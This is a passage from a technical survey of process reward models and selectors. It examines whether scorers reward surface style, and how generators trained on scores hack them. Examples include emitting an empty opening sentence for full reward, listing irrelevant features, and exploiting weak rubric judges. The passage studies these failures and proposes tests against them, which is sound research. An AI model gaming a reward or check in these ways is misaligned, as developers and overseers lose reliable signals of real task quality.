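*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to apply most of this protocol. Its system chooses among finished outputs rather than steps, but the calculations are the same. For each task, the system first writes a set of checks, such as recalculating a percentage in a report from the source data, and then keeps them fixed. An agent produces three outputs: the first uses only the task description, the second also uses the checks and is revised, and the third uses separate advice about how to approach the task. Three language-model judges read the outputs and the check results, then rank the outputs.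 The system keeps the first output unless another ranks higher and fails no check that the first passes.

The researchers ran three rounds on each of 50 office tasks from WorkBuddy Bench and 104 tasks from Claw-Eval, a benchmark for agents in simulated working environments. Both benchmarks grade outputs from 0 to 100. The table shows the average grade and how often each method chose the best of the three outputs.

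| Method | WorkBuddy grade | Best chosen | Claw-Eval grade | Best chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80.38 | 38.2% | 89.11 | 48.3% |
| Always the revised output | 81.10 | 48.7% | 90.97 | 66.0% |
| Reward-based selection | 82.21 | 49.3% | 91.47 | 58.7% |
| Oracle | 87.50 | 100% | 95.10 | 100% |

On WorkBuddy, random choice scores 80.38, the selector 82.21, and an oracle 87.50. The selector therefore gains 1.83 points over random choice, about 26% of the oracle's 7.12-point gain. On Claw-Eval it recovers 39% of the oracle gain. The 95% intervals for the selector's gain over random choice are 0.22 to 3.61 points on WorkBuddy and 1.56 to 3.20 on Claw-Eval. Both exclude zero, which is good evidence that the selector can distinguish better outputs from worse ones in these pools.

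The evidence for the selector itself is much weaker, because always taking the revised output already recovers 10% of the oracle gain on WorkBuddy and 31% on Claw-Eval. Selection beats this simple rule by 1.11 points on WorkBuddy (interval −0.34 to 2.75) and by 0.50 points on Claw-Eval (interval −1.01 to 2.21). Both intervals include a useful gain and a small loss. If the average difference and the variation between tasks stayed the same, WorkBuddy would need about 85 tasks instead of 50 for its interval to just exclude zero.

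Ranking selectors by how often they find the best output can also give a different order from ranking them by average grade. On Claw-Eval, selection chose the best output less often than the simple rule did but had a slightly higher average grade, so its wrong choices must have been closer to the best grade on average. The simple rule was more consistent: the agent passed all three rounds on 87.5% of tasks with it and 83.7% with selection.

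Random choice from the pool scored 80.38 on WorkBuddy, slightly below the ordinary agent's average of 81.05 in separate runs without the pool or selector. The selector's gain over the ordinary agent is therefore only 1.16 points on WorkBuddy, with an interval from −1.60 to 3.96. On Claw-Eval, the gain is 2.03 points, with an interval from 0.90 to 3.21. Leaving out a single WorkBuddy task with a grading fault raises the gain there from 1.16 to 1.89.

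The oracle's lead is probably exaggerated. The oracle picks the output with the highest grade, and part of each grade comes from a language model whose judgements vary. Some of the outputs the oracle picks will have received high grades by chance, so no real selector could gain the full 7.12 points.

Feng and colleagues also report that their checks agree with the benchmark's ordering of outputs on 82% of WorkBuddy pairs and 81% of Claw-Eval pairs. This result is weaker than it sounds because they count a pair as agreeing unless the checks reverse its order, so checks that gave every output the same result would reach 100%. The percentages also apply to an ordering by the share of checks each output passes, but the system uses the judges' ranking to decide which output to keep.

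All the outputs came from one generator, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which also served as the language-model judge in the grading of both benchmarks. The results therefore provide no evidence about other generators, and they could favour outputs that this model rates highly. The comparison with the ordinary agent also does not use equal computation. Writing the checks, revising the outputs and ranking them takes many more model calls than a single attempt, and the researchers lack complete records of the computation used. They acknowledge that they have not compared the system with repeated sampling at equal computation or with a general model as the selector. A direct test would give the ordinary agent enough extra attempts to match the system's total computation, and have the same judges choose among them without the checks.

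## Finding out whether the scorer rewards surface features

Sound reasoning and good presentation often occur together in a scorer's training text. A scorer can therefore do well on a benchmark by recognising surface features, such as length, layout or familiar phrasing, without checking the reasoning. It fails when presentation no longer indicates whether the reasoning is sound, for example when a fluent step is wrong or when a new generator formats its work differently.

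### How a scorer learns shortcuts

*RRM* (2024), a study of reward models trained on preferences, gives the simplest example. If the preferred answer is longer in 80% of training pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens.

A scorer can also learn a shortcut if it checks the reasoning but often misjudges it. Suppose half of the training steps are sound, and 80% of the sound steps but only 40% of the flawed ones put their equations on separate lines. This neat layout doubles the odds that a step is sound, and its absence divides them by three. Consider two candidates from the counting problem. Candidate A is sound but plainly written, while candidate C double-counts but has the neat layout. The table shows the probability that each is sound, as estimated by an ideal scorer that combines the layout with its own judgment of the mathematics. In both rows, that judgment is correct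 for both candidates.

| How often the scorer's reading is right | A: sound, plain layout | C: flawed, neat layout |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The scorer picks A when its reading is usually right, but picks C when its reading is right only 60% of the time, because the layout then outweighs the reading. These scores are the correct probabilities for the training data, so more examples of the same kind would not remove the shortcut. The example suggests that shortcuts do the most damage on hard problems, where the scorer's reading is least reliable.

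*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simulation. People's preferences depended only on an answer's content, but the reward model had a noisy measure of content, and better answers also tended to be longer. The fitted model gave length a weight of about 0.53, so padding an answer by one unit would raise its score by about that much without improving it.

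Length can raise or lower a score. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened reasoning steps by repeating text or having a language model expand them. The longer versions consistently scored higher, although their logic was the same. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favoured verbose answers, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalise them.

Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, found that a prompted judge was biased against long steps. They had GPT-5-mini, a small general model, rate nearly 595,000 steps from PRM800K and compared its verdicts with the human labels. The model accepted 85.0% of steps of 50 to 100 characters but only 62.2% of steps of 200 to 500 characters, although people had marked about the same share of each as sound (91.7% and 92.1%). It was also too strict towards the end of solutions, accepting 59.9% of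 steps in the last fifth when people had accepted 92.1%.

Long steps tend to come late in a solution, so these figures do not separate the effect of length from that of position. Position bias does little harm when a selector compares candidates for the same step, because they all come at the same point. It matters more in a search that compares partial solutions of different lengths. The selectors for terminal agents favoured longer commands that did more work at once, so a preference for length does not always mean that a scorer is rewarding a surface feature.

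### A test with two sides

To separate style from reasoning, a developer can edit a solution in two ways and score it again. One edit changes the wording and keeps the reasoning, while the other keeps the style and breaks the reasoning. For each edit, the result is

ΔR = score after the edit − score before it.

| Version of candidate A | Text | Expected ΔR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The count is 50 + 33 − 16." | – |
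| Reworded | "Add 50 and 33, then take away 16, to get the count." | Close to 0 |
| Broken | "The count is 50 + 33 + 16." | Strongly negative |

A developer needs both edits because a bad scorer can pass either test alone. A scorer that gives every text 0.8 passes the rewording test, and one that gives lower scores to any unfamiliar text can pass the other test.

A small average change in score can still change which candidate the selector picks. If two candidates score 0.82 and 0.78, a rewording that lowers the first score by 0.05 reverses the choice. It is therefore useful to measure both how far rewording moves the scores and how often it changes the winning candidate.

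A harder version of the test combines the two edits by comparing a sound step in the style the scorer scores lowest with a flawed step in the style it scores highest. *One Bias After Another* applies this idea to length, using mathematics answers that can be correct whether short or long. It requires that verbosity alone not lead a reward model to score an incorrect answer above a correct one. This standard is more lenient than requiring scores to be independent of length, and closer to what selecting a step requires.

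### Reward Under Attack

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) ran the two-sided test on two open scorers with 7 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels, looks for the first wrong step, so the paper used its lowest step score as the score of a solution. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the chance of success, so the paper used its score for the last step.

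GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways and checked that each edit had the intended effect. The researchers also reviewed by hand any edit that moved the score by more than 0.5. The table shows the average ΔR, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Add words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
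| Remove words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Remove the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Both scorers did well on the first half of the test, where changes in wording moved most scores by less than 0.1. This result conflicts with the length bias reported in *CoLD*, perhaps because the two studies tested different scorers or added different amounts of text. Either way, a developer has to test a scorer to know whether it has a length bias.

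Results on broken reasoning were much less consistent. A false assumption usually lowered the Qwen scorer's scores sharply, many by a full point, but a substantial group of scores hardly changed. The Skywork scorer's scores fell by only 0.15 on average. Tiwari and colleagues call this a "fluency-logic dissociation" and conclude that the scorers detect fluent text more than valid reasoning.

The study's text and table conflict on which scorer responds more strongly to an unrelated question. According to the text, the Skywork scorer reliably penalises the mismatch, with changes clustering around −0.8, while the Qwen scorer mostly doesn't. But in the table, the Qwen scorer has the larger average fall. The Skywork scorer's average change of −0.20 also means that at most a quarter of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, unless others rose. The results therefore don't show which scorer is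 better at detecting an unrelated question.

Some of the edits may also have been less damaging than intended. In one published example, the edit inserts an unjustified assumption, that two numbers are greater than 20, into a solution about remainders after division by 20. The solution then continues as before, so the calculation and the answer may still be right. The score could reasonably stay high if the scorer predicts success, but it should fall if the scorer checks correctness. The hand review covered only large changes in score, so it would have missed a harmless edit that left the score unchanged.

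#### Rewording text from a trained generator

Tiwari and colleagues then tested what happens when a generator learns to get high scores. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on AIME 2024 competition problems, with a scorer's output as the only reward.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. The researchers then reworded the trained generator's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, and scored them again:

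| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 0.246 |
| Trained generator | 0.641 |
| Trained generator, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the mean score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Style seems to explain a large part of the gain, because rewording should have had little effect if the gain had come entirely from better mathematics.

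The exact share due to training is less certain because the researchers do not report a score for reworded solutions from the untrained generator. Rewording lowered the larger Skywork scorer's scores on ordinary solutions by 0.02. If it lowers every score by that much here, the share falls from 43% to 38%. The small scorer may also be more sensitive to wording in general, which the tests on ordinary text could not show because they used only the 7-billion-parameter version. Comparing 0.169 with the small changes in the first table therefore does not show that training made the problem worse.

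The remaining 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning either. Rewording preserves the number of steps, their order and the confidence of the claims, all of which could raise a score. Accuracy was still close to zero, so much of this 57% probably also came from features unrelated to a correct solution.

Training with the Qwen scorer failed differently: the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the generator had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that checks for mistakes correctly accepts it. The training failed because it rewarded only correctness and did not require an answer.

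The same thing could happen in step selection. If an empty remark scores 0.99 and a useful but slightly risky calculation scores 0.90, the selector keeps the remark. An agent could use up its step limit this way without making an error.

These experiments used a very small generator on problems far beyond its ability. Its accuracy of 3 to 4% is about one of the 30 AIME problems, so even a perfect scorer would have had few correct solutions to reward. The results show that a scorer can give worthless solutions high scores, but not how often this would happen with a generator capable of solving the problems. Tiwari and colleagues also found that text optimised to raise a score could earn flawed solutions high scores, mainly from the smallest of the three scorers.

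### Scorers on unfamiliar generators

Even a generator that wasn't trained against the scorer may write text unlike anything the scorer was trained on. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Qwen scorer and seven generators. Three were *reasoning models*, which are trained to think at length, checking and revising their work, before answering. The other four were ordinary mathematics models that write a solution directly.

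At each step, the system chose greedily among five candidate paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one unguided attempt and the percentage solved with selection. MinervaMath is a set of technical problems.

| Generator | MATH | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary models** | | | |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 18.8 | 11 → 19.5 |
| Mathstral-7B | 40 → 54.6 | 17 → 24.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
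| NuminaMath-7B | 43 → 52.2 | 19 → 21.6 | 10 → 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 66 → 68.8 | 30 → 36.4 | 24 → 25.1 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 54 → 49.4 | 24 → 41.5 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 → 72.8 | 51 → 48.4 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72 → 70.0 | 47 → 46.1 | 15 → 14.3 |

Selection helped the ordinary models on every test set, with relative gains of up to about 75%. It lowered the reasoning models' results in eight of nine cases, by up to 14% in relative terms according to Dontsov and colleagues. The absolute losses ranged from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, and the study gives no confidence intervals for them.

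The exception is DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, whose score rose from 24% to 41.5% with guidance. This contradicts the claim that selection consistently fails to help reasoning models, and the researchers do not discuss it. Without guidance, the same generator solved 32% of the problems at least once in four attempts, and no other guided result in the study exceeds the equivalent unguided figure. The 41.5% may be a mistake, or selection may have helped far more here than anywhere else.

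One possible reason for the contrast is that some reasoning models had less to gain from selection. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of the MATH problems in one attempt and 75% in at least one of four, so even a perfect selector choosing among the four would have added only one point. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the figures were 36% and 53%. But this can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B solved 54% of the MATH problems in one attempt and 65% in at least one of four, and selection still made it worse.

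Longer reasoning also gives a selector more chances to make a bad choice. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this scorer has some trouble with solutions that correct their own mistakes.

#### Was formatting the cause?

Dontsov and colleagues offer another explanation, that the scorer grades reasoning models' text on its formatting instead of its mathematics. They used two methods to examine the scorer's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text.

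The first test was to predict the final score from each layer's activations with a linear formula. On text from ordinary models, the formula explained almost none of the variation in the score when it used early layers, and it worked best in the second half of the network. On text from reasoning models, it already explained more than 60% of the variation at the second layer. Because early layers have done little processing, this suggests that simple properties of the text correlate with the score. But it doesn't show that the scorer uses those properties, or that they are formatting.

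The researchers also used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations down into thousands of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to something recognisable, such as an equation or a punctuation mark. They compared how active every feature was on the two kinds of text:

preference = activity on reasoning models' text / (activity on reasoning models' text + activity on ordinary models' text).

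A feature that is equally active on both kinds of text scores 0.5. They kept features that scored above 0.7, meaning the features were more than 2.3 times as active on reasoning models' text as on the other text, and checked that the difference held on comparisons they had set aside. Of the 50 features that remained, 40 responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters. The other 10 responded to mathematical content or to the way people discuss mathematics.

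From this, Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the scorer relies on style, but the way they chose the features does not support that. Reasoning models format their text differently, so features that respond to formatting would tend to pass the filter whether or not they affect the score. By the same method, a scorer that graded English and French solutions identically would seem to rely on accents, because its features for accents would be more active on the French ones. The filter also excludes features that are equally active on both kinds of text, which could well include one that detects false equations. The 50 features are only 0.15% of the 32,768 in that layer.

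Other research suggests that this way of choosing features tends to find superficial ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words or symbols into non-reasoning text. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

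Ma and colleagues also show mathematically why this can happen. A sparse autoencoder is penalised for each feature it uses. A recurring cue such as the word "wait" needs only one feature, but reasoning takes so many forms that representing it needs many small ones. The method can therefore capture the cue and miss most of the reasoning. They studied language models, not scorers, but finding 40 formatting features out of 50 is less surprising if the method tends to pick out such features anyway.

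*Reward Under Attack* gives some evidence that this scorer does not reward surface features, since rewording ordinary solutions barely changed its scores. However, the test changed words and sentence order, not the spacing and symbols typical of reasoning models.

Two experiments would give a clearer answer. Researchers could switch off the formatting features inside the scorer and measure how much its scores change. They could also rewrite the reasoning models' candidates in the format of ordinary solutions, without changing the mathematics, and run the selection again. If the losses disappeared, formatting would be a likely cause. Without these experiments, the study shows that a scorer can help some generators and fail on others, but it doesn't establish the cause.

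### Does the scorer use the question?

A solution can be valid and still answer the wrong question. In the counting problem, someone who misreads "divisible by 2 or 3" as "divisible by 2 and 3" would correctly find the 16 multiples of 6. A scorer can detect this mistake only by comparing the solution with the question.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed or changed parts of the text given to four open scorers. Removing the question changed the scores least, replacing it with a question from another problem changed them more, and changing its numbers changed them more still, especially on GSM8K. Removing steps from the solution usually changed the scores more than removing the question did, and keeping only the final answer had the largest effect overall.

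They also measured how this affected the choice among finished solutions. The table shows accuracy averaged over four mathematics test sets, calculated from the separate results. The Skywork scorer chose among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the two Llama scorers each chose among eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Text given to the scorer | Skywork PRM, 7B | Llama ORM, 8B | Llama PRM, 8B |
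|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer, one attempt | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 64.5% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the Skywork scorer kept almost all of its benefit, and the two Llama scorers kept 71% and 77% of theirs. With a question from a different problem, all three lost their entire benefit. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is consistent and complete more than whether it follows from the question.

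The results support a weaker conclusion, that scorers may have little need for the question when choosing among candidates. Solutions often repeat the important facts from the question, so a scorer can check most of the work without seeing the question itself. All the candidates also answer the same question, so if few of them have misread it, it gives little help in choosing among them. The scorers do take the question into account, since they perform much worse when given the wrong one. Their strong response to changed numbers is further evidence of this, and a good scorer should respond that way because the solution no longer fits the problem.

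The scorer may reward candidates that consistently misread the question. One way to test for this is to change a single condition in the question, such as "or" to "and", and check whether the original solution's score falls. Removing the question or substituting an unrelated one does not test for this.

### A checklist of tests

The tests below start with simple edits and end with experiments that need new solutions from a generator. A test that should lower the score needs an original with a high score, because a score of 0.1 has little room to fall.

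| Test | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword sound candidates and keep the mathematics | The same candidate wins, so wording has little influence on ordinary text | The winner often changes, so style decides some of the choices |
| Break the reasoning and keep the style | The score falls, so the scorer detects this kind of mistake | The score stays high. A correctness scorer has missed the mistake; for a value scorer, check whether the generator can still recover |
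| Compare a sound step in plain style with a flawed one in polished style | The sound step wins, so reasoning outweighs style | The flawed step wins, so style can override the reasoning |
| Change one number or condition in the question | The score falls, so the scorer compares the solution with the question | The score stays high, so the scorer may accept a good answer to the wrong question |
| Add a true but empty remark to the candidates | A useful step wins | The remark wins, so the scorer rewards avoiding mistakes more than making progress |
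| Train a generator on the scores, then reword its solutions and those of the untrained generator | Both sets of scores change by about the same amount, so there is no sign that training exploited wording | The trained generator's scores fall further, so part of its gain came from style |
| Select among candidates from a new generator and compare with random choice | Selection solves more problems, so the scorer works for this generator | Selection does no better. Reformat the candidates and repeat: if the gain returns, formatting was the likely cause; if not, check how much an oracle selector could gain |

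## Keeping the scorer reliable under optimisation

A scorer that works well when it picks among four candidates can fail when it picks among a thousand. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains a mistake that the scorer rates above every sound step. The selector would pick such a step 0.4% of the time from four candidates, too rarely to affect a benchmark result much, but 63% of the time from 1,000. With 1,000 candidates, the selector keeps only steps from the top of the score range, where the scorer's worst errors are concentrated. The optimisation pressure on the scorer grows with the number of candidates and the number of consecutive choices, and is greatest when developers train the generator on the scores.

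### How far best-of-N can move the output

A common measure of the pressure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary ones. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If selection makes every output it keeps e (2.72) times as likely, the divergence is 1 nat. For best-of-N,

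divergence ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N.

To derive this, let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. That output is selected if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the one selected, so selection multiplies the output's probability by N · u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected outputs, which is ln N + (N − 1) × the average of ln u. That average is −1/N, which gives the formula. The formula is exact if no two outputs have the same score, and ties make the true divergence smaller.

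For N = 8, the limit is 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats. The limits for successive turns add up, so an agent that chooses among eight actions at each of 40 turns can move up to 48 nats from its unguided behaviour. Choosing one of eight whole attempts moves it at most 1.20 nats in total, and choosing one of 1,024 moves it at most 5.9. Reaching 48 nats this way would take about 2 × 10^21 attempts.

The bound limits how far selection can shift the output, but it doesn't predict harm, because its derivation uses only the order of the scores, not their quality. Picking the best of eight actions and picking the longest of eight can both shift the output by 1.20 nats. A large shift can also be useful. In experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, an average K2-Horizon run with eight candidates per turn was long enough for the bound to allow a shift of more than 40 nats, and selection still helped.

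The same derivation does show that choosing among N candidates makes no output more than N times as likely, which limits how common a rare bad step can become. If the generator writes a certain bad step 0.1% of the time, choosing among eight candidates raises that to at most 0.8%. Over 40 turns, the chance that the step appears at least once rises from 4% to at most 27%.

### When stronger selection stops helping

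The best-known experiments on over-optimisation are those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every output would have cost too much, so they treated one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised outputs for the smaller models' scores, using best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N, the true score roughly followed

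gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b). The constants have to be measured for each scorer, so the formula describes the shape of the curve but doesn't say in advance where a new scorer will peak.

Later work looks at why selection from a fixed generator stalls. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse a scorer that only accepts or rejects. Suppose a share p of the candidates are right, and the scorer accepts a share f of the wrong ones and rejects a share m of the right ones. With enough candidates, there is almost always one that the scorer accepts, and the chance that it is right approaches

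p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f).

If half the candidates are right and the scorer accepts 20% of the wrong ones but never rejects a right one, accuracy is limited to 83%, however many candidates the generator writes. If the scorer never accepts a wrong candidate, the limit is 100%, even when it rejects many right ones. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false acceptances limit performance while false rejections only slow the search. That holds when a scorer makes only one kind of error, but when it makes both, false rejections also lower the limit. If the first scorer also rejected half of the right candidates, the limit would fall from 83% to 71%.

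This model produces a plateau. A decline also requires some wrong candidates to score higher than the right ones, and tests with few candidates may not reveal whether that happens. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes a theoretical result on this: the accuracy that selection can ultimately reach depends on how the scorer behaves at cutoffs so strict that it accepts almost no wrong answers, and measurements with little computation cannot predict that.

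### Fixed generators and trained ones

A selector can only choose from what a fixed generator already writes. Training on the scores can make a rare text common. A typical training objective rewards high scores and penalises moving away from the original generator. Agrawal and colleagues give its well-known solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/τ),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the generator writes an empty but overrated phrase 0.1% of the time, and the phrase scores 0.5 higher than anything else. With τ = 0.05, the ideal trained generator writes it 96% of the time. Best-of-8 would raise it to at most 0.8%, and the size of the score gap would make no difference.

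Training can tolerate many scoring errors if they are random. Suppose a checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, with no other pattern. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − m and a wrong one earns f, a difference of 1 − m − f. Training is slower when this difference is small, but it still favours right answers as long as the difference is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves a difference of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on 500 MATH problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. The tolerance depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.

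Errors that a generator can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In an arithmetic experiment in the same survey, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model solved only 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. When the checker accepted such answers only half the time, the model did not exploit the error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. This fits the result from Tiwari and colleagues, whose trained generator lost 43% of its reward gain after a simple rewording.

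### DeepSeek-R1 and the minimum step score

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because labels from models were not good enough and human labelling does not scale. Third, using a learned scorer makes *reward hacking* likely, in which the generator raises its reward without doing the task better, and retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the process. The report says that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and can help guide a search, but that their benefit did not justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

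*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the reward hacking to the way training usually combines step scores. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Suppose a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.6, where the last step is wrong. The first step gets a credit of 2.1, even though the solution fails. In a real training example, the sum made a solution's opening "thinking" steps more likely and its incorrect calculations less likely. The generator then learned to produce thinking steps without solving the problem.

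Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and later steps receive nothing. All four steps in the example would get −0.6. To implement this, the researchers replace each score r_i with

r_i × e^(−r_i/T) / Σ e^(−r_j/T).

When the constant T is small, the lowest score gets almost all the weight, and the ordinary training code can then sum the transformed scores.

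"Stop Summation: Min-Form Credit Assignment Is All Process Reward Model Needs for Reasoning" trained a scorer on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models. When each reasoning step was valued by the sum of its own score and all later scores, training collapsed almost immediately. Using the minimum of those scores instead matched the performance of training on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps. The best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also used checked final answers for 10% of its rewards, and averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks.

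Taking the minimum step score stops a generator from earning more reward by adding good-looking steps, but it can still earn reward by saying almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues report generators that shrank their answers to one step or none, and they had to change how training compares answers to prevent this. Long, repetitive answers that the answer checker wrongly accepted could also make training collapse within five updates. PURE therefore weakens DeepSeek's third objection but doesn't address the other two, since it relies on human step labels from mathematics, where steps are comparatively easy to define.

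The same scorer also worked well for selection. Given 1,024 solutions per problem from a fixed generator, it chose a correct answer for 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. By the bound above, choosing among 1,024 solutions applies no more optimisation pressure than choosing among eight actions on each of five turns.

### Training against an exact judge

Reward hacking is hard to measure because the true quality of an output is usually unknown. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) builds a task in which a program can compute that quality. An access rule allows or blocks an agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model outputs the decision and lists the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can find every smallest set of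 features that settles a decision. The true score is higher when the model lists the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

The researchers trained the model on several flawed scorers while the program tracked the true score, which started at 0.731. Before training, they measured each scorer's *selection error*, how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

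| Scorer used in training | Selection error | Its own score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks that the named features settle the decision | 0.208 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no necessary feature is missing | 0.132 | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |

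The scorer in the second row never penalises irrelevant features, so the model learned to name more of them. The average rose from 6.0 to 7.5 features in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became shorter, so a check on length would have missed the problem. The scorer that checked only the decision failed because it soon gave nearly every attempt full marks, which left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training updates.

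Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that generators hack optimistic scorers, which overrate outputs on average, while random noise only dilutes the training signal. The final true scores suggest that noise is more harmful than this, since a scorer that misread 15% of features did about as much damage as the optimistic scorer in the second row. The practical difference is that the noisy scorer gave visibly poor scores, whereas the optimistic scorer gave almost perfect ones while the true score fell.

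Some imperfect scorers did harm, but a language-model judge did not, even though it initially overrated the explanations and the researchers informally expected the generator to exploit it. Its selection error was only 0.090, and the true score ended at 0.865, about the same as with the exact scorer. Measuring selection error before training therefore seems more useful than checking whether the scores are too high.

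The test predicts the type of failure better than it predicts the size. In a second implementation, the scorer in the second row did damage in all 10 runs, but the true score ended only 0.017 to 0.096 below that of exact training, compared with 0.218 in the original implementation. Five attempts to explain the difference failed. All the models were small and explained access decisions, so the numbers may not apply to mathematics or agents.

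### Weak judges, strong judges and incomplete criteria

Open-ended tasks have no exact judge, so developers often write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, for each question. They then reward the model being trained according to the weighted share of criteria that a language model marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three frontier models not used in training checked the results.

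Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science. Larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter generators exploited the weak judge in the same way. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge later lost a quarter of its initial improvement, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

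Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited a criterion in about 10% of its medical judgements. That figure covers all criteria, not just newly credited ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the 39%. Still, it would have been hard to predict from it that most of the newly credited criteria would eventually be wrong.

A better judge didn't solve the other problem, the rubric itself. On medical questions, when the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. A step scorer prompted with a list of desirable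 properties could have the same weakness and accept a step that mentions all the right things but gets one of them wrong.

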